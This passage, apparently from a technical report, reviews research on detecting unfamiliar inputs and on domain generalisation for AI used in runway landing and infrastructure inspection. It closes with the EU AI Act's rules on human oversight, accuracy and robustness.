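Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that failures like the motorway case follow from what these scores measure. Scores based on raw outputs measure how sure the network is about which known label fits, while distance scores measure whether the features are unusual. An operator wants to know whether the input comes from a different distribution, which neither kind of score establishes.

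A network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks was tested on dogs. The Mahalanobis distance gave an area under the curve of 0.537, where 0.5 is chance, because the network had never needed to tell cats from dogs. Across 14 networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, scores based on raw outputs missed over 60% of unfamiliar images on average when the threshold was set to accept 95% of familiar ones. Familiar photographs showing several objects also lowered the networks' confidence, and the scores could hardly distinguish them from novel images.

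To estimate the best that any detector could do with the same features, the researchers trained a classifier on both familiar and novel images. It could not fully separate them. The researchers call the remaining error irreducible, which is too strong, because their classifier was linear and a more flexible one might reduce the error. The stronger evidence of a limit is that when they kept only the feature directions that best revealed one novel dataset, detection of that dataset improved but detection of others got worse, so a developer who doesn't know what kind of novel input will appear cannot choose which directions to keep.

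Li and colleagues also tested the usual remedies.

| Remedy | Result |
|---|---|
| Combine distance with class probability | Helped some networks on some datasets, with no consistent gain |
| Train the network to be unsure about sample outliers | Better detection on most datasets, but accuracy on degraded images of familiar classes fell by over 10% |
| Ensembles and other estimates of the model's own uncertainty | This uncertainty shrinks as familiar training data grow, though novel inputs stay just as novel |
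| Add a "none of these" class | With cups and skyscrapers as examples, it worked for bottles and cans but not for hamsters and mice |
| Larger networks and more pretraining | Slow improvement, with over 5% "irreducible" error in the largest network |

The argument proves that these scores carry no guarantee, but not that they usually fail. A network that classifies a thousand kinds of object has to learn many features, and some of them will often distinguish a novel object from the known ones. A binary classifier for cracks or runways needs far fewer features, so the argument is a more serious concern for models in this field than for those in most benchmarks.

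Li and colleagues advise developers to decide first whether they want detection or generalisation, because training for one can harm the other, as it did with the sample outliers.

### Images that look too likely

A detector could also model the images themselves, without using a classifier. A generative model learns a probability density p(x) over whole images, and the detector would reject any image with a low density. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, found that this can fail completely. They trained a model called Glow on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and tested it on photographs of house numbers. CIFAR-10's own test images averaged 3.46 bits per dimension and the house numbers 2.39, where a lower figure means a more likely image. Each image has 3,072 dimensions, so Glow assigned the house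 numbers a higher likelihood by about 3,300 bits per image on average.

Two other types of generative model made the same mistake, but a model trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihood to images of animals and vehicles. Nalisnick and colleagues trace the effect in a simplified version of Glow largely to the variance of the data. The house numbers vary less from pixel to pixel and sit within the range that the model learned. For example, in a model where each of 3,072 pixels varies independently around grey, the single most likely image is plain grey, although the model would almost never produce it. A landing camera in thick fog might produce a similar image.

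A detector could also reject images whose likelihood is unusually high. This would catch the house numbers but help less where the likelihoods of familiar and unfamiliar images overlap. When Nalisnick and colleagues trained Glow on ImageNet, it assigned CIFAR-10 images only slightly higher likelihoods than ImageNet images. Li and colleagues raise the more basic objection that, by Bayes' rule, the probability that x is novel depends on the ratio p(x | novel) / p(x), and a generative model of familiar images supplies only the denominator. In their experiments, better models of the familiar data were sometimes worse detectors.

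### What no algorithm can learn

In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), Fang, Li and colleagues asked whether any algorithm could do the job, given only familiar examples. Let α be the share of novel inputs in use. The risk of a decision rule h is

R_α(h) = (1 − α)·R_in(h) + α·R_out(h),

where R_in is its expected loss on familiar inputs and R_out its expected loss on novel ones. OOD detection is learnable over a set of possible situations if one algorithm approaches the lowest achievable risk in all of them as the number of training examples grows. Fang and colleagues proved that, when α is unknown, this requires

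min R_α = (1 − α)·min R_in + α·min R_out

for every α. In words, a single rule must be able to do as well on familiar and novel inputs together as separate rules could do on each.

This condition fails when the same picture can come from either the familiar or the novel source, and the available rules include one that is perfect on familiar inputs and another that is perfect on novel ones. The right-hand side is then zero, but the left-hand side is not, because any rule must either accept or reject that picture and will sometimes be wrong. No algorithm succeeds over a set of situations that includes such a case.

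Detection can be unlearnable even when familiar and novel inputs never overlap. Fang and colleagues proved this for the set of all such situations under three conditions: the family of rules has a finite VC dimension (a standard measure of how flexible it is), every input is rejected by at least one rule, and there is no upper limit on how many inputs a rule can accept. The difficulty is that a finite training set leaves gaps, which may contain familiar inputs that the sample happened to miss or novel ones, and the training data look the same in both cases.

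These theorems rule out a detector that works in every setting, but the same paper proves that detection is learnable in some settings, including one where the unfamiliar images clearly differ from the familiar ones in content and style. The journal version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), extends the results to the area under the curve and advises designing different detectors for different settings.

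*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) relaxes the definition of learnability so that the number of examples needed may depend on the situation. Detection then becomes learnable if novel inputs always lie at least some fixed distance from familiar ones, or if the two distributions do not overlap and one of them is smooth enough, though absence of overlap alone is still insufficient. However, an operator cannot know in advance how many images will suffice unless the familiar data also lie within a known range. Subtle novelties also lack the fixed distance. For example, map cracking that resembles a rough finish may lie very close to the training data.

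### Obvious and subtle novelty in current tests

Benchmark results are consistent with this. OpenOOD, a widely used benchmark, separates "near" datasets, whose objects resemble the familiar classes, from "far" ones. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) lists SSB-hard and NINCO as near for ImageNet, and iNaturalist (plants and animals) and Textures as far. The table gives the share of novel images that a detector misses when it rejects 5% of familiar ones. Two rows come from *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026), which tested ConvNeXt V2, a modern image network. The other row, from *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026), covers a detector that uses both images and text.

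| Detector | SSB-hard (near) | NINCO (near) | iNaturalist (far) | Textures (far) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt V2, highest class probability | 62% | 45% | 11% | 49% |
| ConvNeXt V2, highest raw score | 53% | 35% | 6% | 41% |
| Image and text | – | 61% | – | 18% |

Inputs that differ only slightly from the training data are usually harder to detect, but the labels "near" and "far" predict difficulty only loosely. For example, ConvNeXt V2 missed more of the "far" textures than of the "near" NINCO objects.

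Results are worse on a harder test. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) draws its unfamiliar images from ImageNet's validation set, so detectors cannot identify them by photographic style. Across all the networks tested, the best of 21 detectors still missed 64.4% of these images. The same study found that older benchmarks can make detectors look worse than they are. Cleaning 11 popular test sets reduced the average share of missed images from 22.6% to 12.2%.

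Detectors can do no better than chance on data other than photographs. *MOOD* (2026) tested them in 264 settings on models that predict the properties of materials. Every detector that had seen no novel examples had a median area under the curve within 0.01 of chance. Distance scores did best, but choosing the best one in each setting still gave an average of only 0.553. This matters for infrastructure because most monitoring data are also unlike the photographs researchers use to develop these scores.

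### Detectors in a safety case

A safety case is the documented argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Hodge and colleagues warn engineers against treating a detector's benchmark score as part of the proof. A detector that is right 99% of the time can still permit a serious accident in the other 1%, so the case has to show how each missed input affects the whole system. They want testable requirements, such as a maximum false alarm rate at a stated detection rate, instead of a promise of "robust" detection.

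The area under the curve can also favour the wrong detector, because in a safety-critical system a missed novel input is usually worse than a false alarm. An alarm can also be correct but useless. Hodge and colleagues describe a robot trained in buildings with white ceilings, which may become uncertain under a black one although the colour does not affect whether it hits anything.

Detectors that use the model's internal features share its weaknesses, as the scope monitor did under heavy noise. Independent detectors avoid this but need extra computing time. Few papers report how long a detector takes to run, and fewer give the worst-case time, the figure needed for a landing system. If conditions change permanently, engineers have to retrain the detector along with the model and revise the safety case for both.

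### After a rejection

Rejecting a picture makes a landing safer only if the aircraft has a safer alternative. The standard one is a go-around, in which the aircraft abandons the approach, climbs and tries again. An airliner flying at a typical landing speed of 140 knots takes about 75 seconds to get from 3 to 0.08 nautical miles from the runway. A rejection at the farther distance leaves more than a minute to react, while one at the nearer distance leaves about two seconds.

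A go-around works well against a passing problem such as glare. It helps less if the runway itself is unfamiliar, because the next approach will produce the same rejection and use more fuel. The monitors in the landing study also reject images far too often for a single rejection to trigger a go-around. With 41% of images rejected, an approach that needed ten independent pictures to pass would succeed about once in 190 attempts. Successive pictures are not independent, so the real success rate would be higher, but a practical system would still have to wait for several rejections in a row, which would lose time.

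A second sensor can expose errors that no score computed from the image alone will reveal. Satellite and inertial navigation give the aircraft's position, and the runway's coordinates are known, so software can calculate where in the image the runway should appear. A motorway half a mile from the runway would fail this check, however much it looked like a runway. The check stops working when the navigation signal is jammed or wrong. The domain monitor relies on the same sensors, so one fault could disable both the monitor and the check.

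Control can also pass to a simpler program. Hodge and colleagues describe a design in which switching logic continually calculates the states a vehicle could soon reach, and hands control to a safety controller if any is dangerous. On an aircraft, a controller that only levels the wings and climbs would be much easier to verify than one that lands, but it would still need correct measurements of speed and height.

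The last option is the pilot, who can tell a motorway from a runway and ask air traffic control for help. But the pilot needs time to understand what has gone wrong, and frequent false alarms use up the attention that the monitor depends on. In bridge inspection, a rejected picture can wait until an engineer visits the deck, so the limit is how many rejected pictures people can check.

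## Benchmarks that test models on conditions absent from training

When a monitor rejects a picture, a pilot or an engineer has to deal with it. Researchers in domain generalisation try to reduce that work by making the model accurate in unfamiliar conditions. A developer trains the model on data from several environments, or domains, such as four bridges, and wants it to give correct answers at a fifth bridge that contributed no data. In the related field of domain adaptation, the developer also has unlabelled pictures of the fifth bridge.

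In large comparisons since 2020, most training methods designed to prepare models for conditions absent from training have improved little on careful ordinary training. Pretraining on huge collections of web images helps much more, but researchers disagree about how much of that gain is generalisation.

### A bound with two unknown terms

The best-known theoretical result comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. Let S be the source, where the training data come from, and T the target, where the model will work. For every model h in a given family, and leaving out a small correction for sampling error,

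ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ.

The first term on the right is the model's error on the source. The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of source and target error that any single model in the family achieves. Any two models in the family give different answers on some share of source inputs and some share of target inputs. The distance d is twice the largest gap between those two shares over all pairs of models.

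Suppose a crack-detection model has an error of 2% on the old bridges, and λ is 3%. If some pair of models in the family disagrees on 5% of the old pictures and 45% of the new ones, half of d is at least 40%, so the upper bound on the error at the new bridge is at least 45% (2% + 40% + 3%). The real error may be far lower, because the bound has to cover the worst model in the family.

For flexible models, the guarantee often disappears. In the earlier example of cats, dogs and a coloured pixel, two rules agreed on every training photograph and disagreed on every photograph with a yellow pixel. If the family contains both rules and all the target photographs have the yellow pixel, half of d is 100%. A large network can usually learn to tell one site's pictures from another's, and a family that can do this tends to contain many such pairs of rules.

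An operator who doesn't yet know the target can calculate only the first term. Estimating d requires unlabelled samples from both the source and the target, and *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) notes that estimating λ usually requires at least some labelled target data.

One remedy is to shrink d by learning features that look the same at every site, but this can increase λ. *Joint Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020) cites an experiment in which features trained to match across domains had a much higher joint error than those of an ordinary pretrained network. This could happen if, for example, most tiles from one bridge are sound and most from another are cracked, because making the two sets of features look alike would mix cracked tiles with sound ones.

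In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) considered three assumptions about the site where a model is trained and the target site where it is used: the inputs at the two sites are similar, one model works well at both, and each input has the same correct answer at both (covariate shift). They proved that if only covariate shift and one of the other two assumptions hold, no algorithm is guaranteed to work well at the target site without labelled data from it.

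One of their examples can be restated with sensor readings. The readings at an old plant are 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and so on, all sound, while those at a new plant are 0, 0.2, 0.4 and so on, all faulty. The model can only choose a cut-off below which it reports a fault. No reading is sound at one plant and faulty at the other, and finer spacing can make the two sets of readings arbitrarily similar. But a cut-off that classifies every reading correctly at the old plant is wrong about nearly every reading at the new one.

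No real plant behaves like this, but concluding that requires knowledge about plants, which the algorithm does not have. The theorems also cover learners with unlabelled target data, which the developer lacks in domain generalisation.

### What each method assumes

Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), pools data from all the training sites and minimises the average error. Specialised methods also use labels showing which site each example came from, or change training in some other way, and each relies on an assumption about the new site.

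Invariant learning looks for features that stay predictive everywhere. CORAL, an early method, penalises differences between sites in the mean and covariance of the features. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for features φ on which one final classifier w is the best choice at every training site d:

w minimises R_d(w∘φ) for every d,

where R_d is the expected error at site d. Suppose inspectors had chalked a mark beside 90% of the cracks at one bridge and 50% at another. The best classifier for the first bridge would give the chalk more weight than the best classifier for the second, so IRM discourages its use. The dark line of the crack itself deserves similar weight at both. But if inspectors at all the training bridges had marked the same share of cracks, the chalk would pass the test, and the model could then miss cracks at a bridge that nobody had marked.

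Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) protects the worst-served group by minimising the largest error at any training site:

min over h of max over d of R_d(h).

If a model's largest error across four sites is 6%, its expected error on any mixture of inputs from those sites is also at most 6%. This bound does not apply to a fifth site whose inputs are not such a mixture.

Augmentation alters the training pictures, for example by cropping them or changing their colours. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) describes it as "feature removal", because a model trained on randomly recoloured pictures cannot rely on colour. This works if the developer correctly guesses which features will change at the new site and removes nothing the model needs. Rotating pictures is harmless for a model that only has to find cracks, but it hurts one that has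 to tell lengthwise cracks from crosswise ones.

Weight averaging acts on the network's internal numbers, which keep shifting during training. Instead of the last set, the developer uses the average of many:

θ̄ = (θ_1 + θ_2 + … + θ_n) / n.

The averaged weights tend to lie in a flat region, where small changes to them hardly affect the error. If moving to a new site changes the error surface only slightly, a model in a flat region should lose little accuracy. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) also lists ensembles, which combine the answers of several networks, among the established strategies. Using averaged weights takes less computation because only one network has to run.

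### DomainBed

By 2020, researchers had published dozens of such methods, often using different networks, datasets and ways of choosing settings. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built a common test, DomainBed, to compare nine methods, including ordinary training, on seven image datasets. Two contain handwritten digits, rotated by different angles in one and coloured in ways that partly reveal the label in the other. PACS contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object, and DomainNet has a similar design. VLCS combines four photograph collections, and Office-Home shows everyday objects in several styles. Terra Incognita, the closest of the seven to infrastructure monitoring, contains photographs of animals taken by fixed wildlife cameras at different locations.

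For each dataset, they hid each domain in turn, trained on the others and tested on the hidden one. They tried 20 random combinations of settings for each method and ran the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total. The table shows average accuracy in percent for some of the methods, under three rules for choosing among the 20 combinations.

| Method | Chosen on held-back data from the training domains | Chosen by leaving out one training domain at a time | Chosen on data from the test domain |
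|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 67.0 | 63.8 | 68.9 |
| CORAL | 67.2 | 63.9 | 69.1 |
| Mixup (blends pictures from different domains) | 67.1 | 63.6 | 69.0 |
| MMD (matches feature distributions) | 66.8 | 64.7 | 69.4 |
| IRM | 66.0 | 62.9 | 69.2 |
| Group DRO | 65.5 | 61.8 | 68.4 |

No method beat ordinary training by as much as one point under any of the rules. Ordinary training also beat the best earlier published averages on four of the datasets, for example with 85.7% against 84.5% on PACS. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz attribute this to a larger network, strong augmentation and careful tuning, and add that the specialised methods might also gain from these changes. Much of the apparent progress had therefore come from weak baselines, but the result doesn't refute the earlier work.

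The rule for choosing a model matters because developers have no validation data from the unknown site. On the coloured digits, IRM reached 70.2% when the researchers chose its settings on the test domain, but 51.8% when they chose on the training domains and 36.3% when they left out one training domain at a time. Colour helps in some domains and misleads in others, so choosing a candidate for its accuracy on the training domains can favour the one that relies most on colour. IRM had produced a better candidate, but identifying it required labelled data from the test domain, and a developer with such data could have trained on them.

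For this reason, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a method without a rule for choosing its settings is incomplete. Published scores for new methods are somewhat suspect if the paper doesn't state the rule. The problem was still a concern in 2026, when *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* cited DomainBed's result as the reason for a similar re-test of methods that combine several kinds of input.

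### WILDS and shifts from real use

Some benchmarks test whether a model trained on photographs can recognise cartoons. Few people need such a model, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that the easiest solution for anyone who did would be to label some cartoons. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) instead collects ten datasets in which the shift comes from actual use, such as a different hospital, camera or year.

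The table covers five of them. The last column gives the best result from CORAL, IRM and group DRO.

| Task (measure) | New condition | Familiar conditions | New condition, ordinary training | New condition, best specialised method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumours in tissue slides (accuracy) | Another hospital | 93.2 | 70.3 | 68.4 |
| Animal species (macro F1) | Other wildlife cameras | 47.0 | 31.0 | 32.8 |
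| Genetic changes in cell images (accuracy) | Other laboratory batches | 39.8 | 29.9 | 28.4 |
| Land use from satellite images (accuracy in worst region) | Later years | 48.6 | 32.3 | 31.7 |
| Toxic online comments (accuracy for worst group) | Each demographic group separately | 92.2 | 56.0 | 70.0 |

A model that correctly classifies 93% of slides from familiar hospitals but 70% from a new one would be a serious clinical problem. Part of that drop may occur because the new hospital's slides are harder to classify, since the two figures come from different slides. Koh and colleagues tested this possibility for the cell and satellite images by also training a model on a mixture that included data from the new condition. That model did much better on the same kind of test data, so unfamiliarity caused most or all of the losses on those images.

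Group DRO's success with online comments fits its assumption, since every demographic group was present in the training data and the method only had to keep the model from performing poorly on some of them. None of the three methods helped much when the new condition was absent from training, and IRM lowered the score on wildlife cameras from 31.0 to 15.1.

These losses are weak evidence of how often shifts do harm, because Koh and colleagues selected datasets in which performance fell. They also list real shifts that caused no appreciable fall, including one between locations in driving scenes. An operator therefore can't assume in advance whether a new site will cause a failure. *Wild-Time* (2022) extends the approach to gradual change, which is relevant to structures that stay in use for decades, with seven datasets that follow their subject over time.

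### Does large-scale pretraining solve the problem?

DomainBed started from networks trained on ImageNet, a set of about 1.3 million photographs. Developers now often start from CLIP, a type of model trained on hundreds of millions of web images with captions. CLIP converts a picture and a sentence into lists of numbers, and is trained to make the lists similar when the sentence describes the picture. It can classify a picture without further training by comparing it with sentences such as "a photo of a dog".

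*Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (Teterwak, Saito and colleagues, 2024) repeated the DomainBed procedure with a large pretrained model on the five non-digit datasets. This time the specialised methods clearly beat ordinary training, which averaged 65.5%. CLIPood, which keeps the retrained network close to the original, averaged 78.1%. The original model scored 71.5% with no further training, so ordinary training had made it worse, presumably by overwriting useful features. The comparison is somewhat unfair to ordinary training, because the paper used recommended settings and did not repeat DomainBed's wide search over settings. Still, the finding that nothing beats ordinary training does not seem to carry over to large pretrained models.

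To find out where the gains came from, they measured how closely the original model's numbers for each test picture, before any retraining, matched those for its correct label. They discarded the lowest-scoring pictures, many of which had wrong labels, and split the rest into well-aligned and poorly aligned groups. Accuracy is in percent.

| Training | Well aligned | Poorly aligned |
|---|---|---|
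| None (original model) | 79.0 | 48.1 |
| Ordinary | 71.1 | 47.0 |
| Weight averaging (MPA) | 79.8 | 53.0 |
| CLIPood | 84.7 | 57.1 |
| Weight averaging, with features kept close to the original (MIRO + MPA) | 84.1 | 57.2 |
| Including data from the test domain | 91.0 | 75.8 |

The last row shows that poorly aligned pictures are partly just harder. But the best method trails a model trained on the test domain by nearly 19 points on these pictures, compared with about 6 on the well-aligned ones. Teterwak and colleagues conclude that current methods mostly exploit what the model learned in pretraining and add few new features that generalise. Weight averaging beats ordinary training by six points on the poorly aligned pictures, which suggests that their conclusion is a little too pessimistic.

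Pictures in which the labelled object was small tended to be poorly aligned, which matters for inspection because a crack fills a tiny part of most photographs. On the poorly aligned wildlife pictures, the best method reached only 24.9%, against 83.2% for a model trained on pictures from the test cameras. The wildlife pictures came from fixed cameras at new locations, and many infrastructure monitors work the same way.

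### Removing a style from web-scale data

CLIP may score well on sketches only because its training data contained many of them. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) tested this in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* by removing the relevant examples and retraining, as other researchers did to test weather models on hurricanes.

Researchers labelled 19,000 web images by hand as natural pictures, "renditions" (such as sketches, paintings and clip art) or ambiguous, and used most of them to train classifiers that sorted about 200 million more. At least 16 million of the images were renditions. The researchers then trained one CLIP model on 57 million natural images and another on a random sample of the same size that included renditions. On cleaned test sets, the two models were about equally accurate on natural images (39.7% and 37.0%), but on renditions the model trained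 only on natural images scored 17.8% and the other scored 39.6%. A third model, trained after 13 million of the natural images were replaced with renditions, scored 40.8% on renditions.

On most rendition tests, the model trained on natural images was about 40% as accurate as the other model. This disadvantage hardly changed as the training set grew from 4 million to 57 million images. Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that web-scale training creates an illusion of generalisation, and that the problem remains unsolved.

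"Illusion" is a fair word for the benchmark scores, but some of the paper's own evidence is more encouraging. A score of 17.8% across many classes is far better than guessing. In a further experiment, models trained on more natural images needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions. Ordinary data therefore made each example of the new style more useful, though they did not replace those examples. This could help an operator a lot if they have only a few dozen pictures of a rare type of damage.

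### Distortions that the web does not contain

*LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) instead leaves the training data unchanged and tests models on images distorted so strangely that even web-scale data should hardly contain anything like them. Older tests add blur, noise or fog, which are common in web images. *LAION-C* uses six artificial distortions, including one that rebuilds the picture as a mosaic of other pictures and one that scatters small patches of unrelated images over it. Each distortion has five strengths. Models must choose among 16 categories, so guessing would score about 6%.

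The study tested 58 vision models, two general chatbot models and 19 students. Each student saw 600 pictures for 2.5 seconds each and had two seconds to answer after each one. Accuracy is the percentage of correct answers, averaged over all strengths.

| Model or person | All distortions | Mosaic | Geometric shapes | Scattered patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best model (EVA-G) | 67.5 | 48.8 | 81.0 | 53.4 |
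| Best person | 55.2 | 58.0 | 40.4 | 35.7 |
| GPT-4o | 54.1 | 42.8 | 54.2 | 36.5 |
| Average person | 47.0 | 50.8 | 34.3 | 29.1 |
| ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet only | 19.9 | 28.0 | 21.2 | 7.0 |

A few years earlier, people easily beat models on similar tests. On this one, the best model beat the best person by 12 points overall. GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from 2024 that newer models have since surpassed, nearly matched that person. This is strong evidence that large-scale training improves more than models' familiarity with the test conditions.

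The comparison is limited because the students had a few seconds and no practice with these distortions, whereas a bridge inspector can take minutes, move the lamp and look again. The models also seem to have used different cues. At the highest strength, the patches covered about 92% of the object, and Li and colleagues suspect that models identified it partly from the background. Water in the background helps to identify a boat, but sound concrete doesn't help to identify a crack. Models and people also tended to make different mistakes, with agreement below about 0.45 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 means errors on exactly the same pictures.

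The models were also far from the best possible score. One identified 99.8% of undistorted pictures but 57% of distorted ones. After Li and colleagues trained it on the distortions, it identified 88% of the distorted pictures. Those pictures therefore still contained most of the information needed to identify them, but the model could not use it until it was trained on distorted examples.

### Scale and guarantees

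The best argument for scale is that an operator wants correct answers in fog, even if the model gets them from foggy training pictures rather than by generalising. Collecting more varied data makes unfamiliar conditions familiar, and it has raised scores more reliably than any method in DomainBed. Where researchers have managed to construct conditions that the web lacks, large models still do far better than small ones. Their features also make it easier to learn a new condition from a few examples.

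The opposing case starts from the theorems, which imply that any guarantee about an unseen site needs an assumption about how that site differs. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call these assumptions untestable and note that ordinary training also assumes that new data come from the same distribution. More data can make an assumption more plausible but cannot supply a guarantee. The removal experiment shows what can happen when the relevant examples are missing.

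These positions are compatible, because one concerns average performance and the other concerns what an engineer can promise. The practical disagreement is about which unfamiliar conditions additional data will cover. *Divergent Paths* (2026) gives an example from another field, a model that predicts whether an AI agent's attempt at a task will succeed. When the training data covered two agent models instead of one, the area under the curve for an unseen agent model rose from 0.795 to 0.835. On unseen benchmarks, the trained predictor did no better than an untrained one, however much data it had. Similarly, photographs from a thousand more cameras would probably help a crack-detection model with a new camera, but there is no reason to expect them to help as much with a new kind of crack.

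Infrastructure is a hard case for large-scale pretraining because the web contains few ultrasonic scans of welds and few labelled pictures of rare damage. In the earlier crack tests, pretraining helped much more on new photographs than on laser scans. Engineering assumptions may be easier to defend here than in general image recognition, because engineers can explain why a crack reflects sound in a certain way in any pipe, and no comparable theory exists for sketches.

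### Rare faults, new faults and few sites

DomainBed scores methods by average accuracy, so a method can improve its score while missing every example of a rare class. WILDS partly corrects this by using macro F1 on its wildlife camera dataset, which gives a rare species the same weight as a common one. But the rare species still appear in the training data, while the most serious fault an infrastructure operator faces may be absent from the monitoring model's training data.

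The benchmarks also mostly change the inputs but keep the same labels. For example, models must classify tumour and healthy tissue in slides from a new hospital, or recognise the same objects drawn in a new style. None of the scores above measures how a model handles a kind of fault that was absent from training, such as map cracking. Researchers usually use detectors of unfamiliar inputs for that.

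The size of the datasets makes the shortage of independent sites easier to overlook. The tumour dataset has 455,954 images, but they come from five hospitals, and the fall to 70.3% was measured at only one new hospital. The wildlife dataset has fewer than half as many images but covers 323 cameras, so its results are a better guide to performance at the next location.

A short calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a developer tests a model at n new sites, chosen at random, and it works at all of them. With 95% confidence, the share of sites at which it would fail is then below

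1 − 0.05^(1/n).

This is 45% for 5 sites, 14% for 20, and about 1% for 300. Taking more photographs at the same five bridges does not change the 45% figure. Few operators have 20 independent sites with known damage, and competing operators may not share theirs. Having few sites also weakens the training methods, since a misleading cue such as the chalk marks is more likely to hold across four bridges than across four hundred.

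A benchmark for infrastructure could hold back sites and fault types from training separately. Researchers would train a model on some fault types at some sites, then test it on familiar faults at a new site, a new fault at a familiar site, and a new fault at a new site. The Oak Ridge weld tests included a small, unplanned version of this, in which one model did far better on a new type of flaw in a familiar pipe than on a familiar type of flaw in another specimen. Two specimens are too few to show whether that pattern is typical, but with twenty, a utility could find out whether to spend its next budget on collecting data from more kinds of flaw or from more pipes.

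## Rules that require human oversight of AI in infrastructure

No test can cover every fault and condition that a monitoring model will meet over decades of use, so regulators have mostly required a person to oversee the model. A person can stop a system, or look for evidence that the model does not use, as EDF did when it cut out sections of pipe. Someone must also be accountable for a missed crack, and a regulator cannot penalise software.

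Holding someone responsible and catching the model's errors are both good reasons to require human oversight, but they call for different rules. Naming a person is enough to establish responsibility, but a regulator who wants errors caught needs to know how many that person catches. Few current rules require anyone to measure this.

### Infrastructure under the EU AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, applies most of its technical requirements to "high-risk" systems. Annex III (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu) lists among these AI systems intended as safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. That entry does not include railways. Aircraft come under aviation law, so the Act's technical requirements would not apply directly to the runway detector described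 earlier, but the European Commission must take them into account when it writes aviation rules.

In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* changed the definition of a safety component. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. The provider (the company that develops or sells the system) determines the intended purpose. Systems that serve only non-safety purposes, such as convenience, performance optimisation or quality control, do not qualify unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

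A system that detects contaminated water and shuts a valve would probably qualify. A model that detects cracks in bridges is harder to classify. Its provider could describe it as a tool for planning maintenance efficiently, and its failure does not weaken the bridge. But if the model has replaced an inspector who would have found the crack, its failure endangers people. It is also unclear whether inspecting a bridge is part of the management and operation of road traffic.

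The European Commission's guidelines on these questions are still in draft. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, describes them as narrow, with several conditions that must all be met. The Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page gives one example that qualifies, a fire alarm control system in a cloud computing centre, which protects people much more directly than an inspection tool does.

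### What Article 14 asks of overseers

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them during use. Under the current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for anomalies and unexpected performance
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
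- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- interrupt the system so that it halts in a safe state

For inspection models, the ability to interrupt matters least, because a model has already finished by the time it has labelled a cracked tile "no crack". An engineer can override that label only if somebody looks at it. Understanding the system's limits is more useful, but a provider cannot warn about map cracking if nobody thought of it. The provider could at least list the crack types in the training data, so that an engineer who knew a bridge had a different type would have a reason to inspect it by hand.

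The provision on automation bias is unusual because it puts a psychological finding into law. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act focuses on providers and does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias, and that the awareness requirement will be hard to enforce. This seems right, since a provider might satisfy the requirement with a paragraph in the manual while the operator gives each inspector thousands of alarms to review. However, the Act separately requires operators to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

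Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for policing and border control. Infrastructure has no such rule, and adding one would do little about missed defects, because the second person would check only the cracks that the model reported.

### Article 15 and unexpected situations

Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. According to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, providers must declare the system's accuracy in the instructions for use and make the system "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment. The European Commission's *Article 15* page adds that providers may achieve this resilience through redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans.

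The Act's preamble comes closer to addressing unfamiliar inputs. The passage in DATUREX's *Recital 75* mentions "unexpected situations" and suggests mechanisms that safely interrupt a system when it operates outside predetermined boundaries. The domain monitor for runway detection worked this way, but such a check would miss a new kind of crack photographed under approved conditions.

*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in the Act's robustness provisions. Neither Article 14 nor Article 15 expressly requires a test on faults or sites left out of training, so the declared accuracy may not apply to an operator's structure if its concrete differs from the concrete in the provider's data.

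### The new timetable

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the July regulation, in force since 27 July, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, including infrastructure, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the laws in Annex I.

Systems already on the market by then are largely exempt. A provider that has lawfully sold one unit before the deadline may keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements, as long as it does not significantly change the design. But if the system is meant for public authorities, its provider and users must comply by 2 August 2030. This exception is important here because many road agencies and waterworks are public.

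The exemption could discourage private operators from improving their systems. A provider who redesigns an old crack-detection model to recognise new kinds of damage may have to bring the whole system into compliance, but would not have to if they left the model alone. It is not obvious from the regulation whether retraining on new examples counts as a significant change of design.

### Guidance from CISA and partner governments

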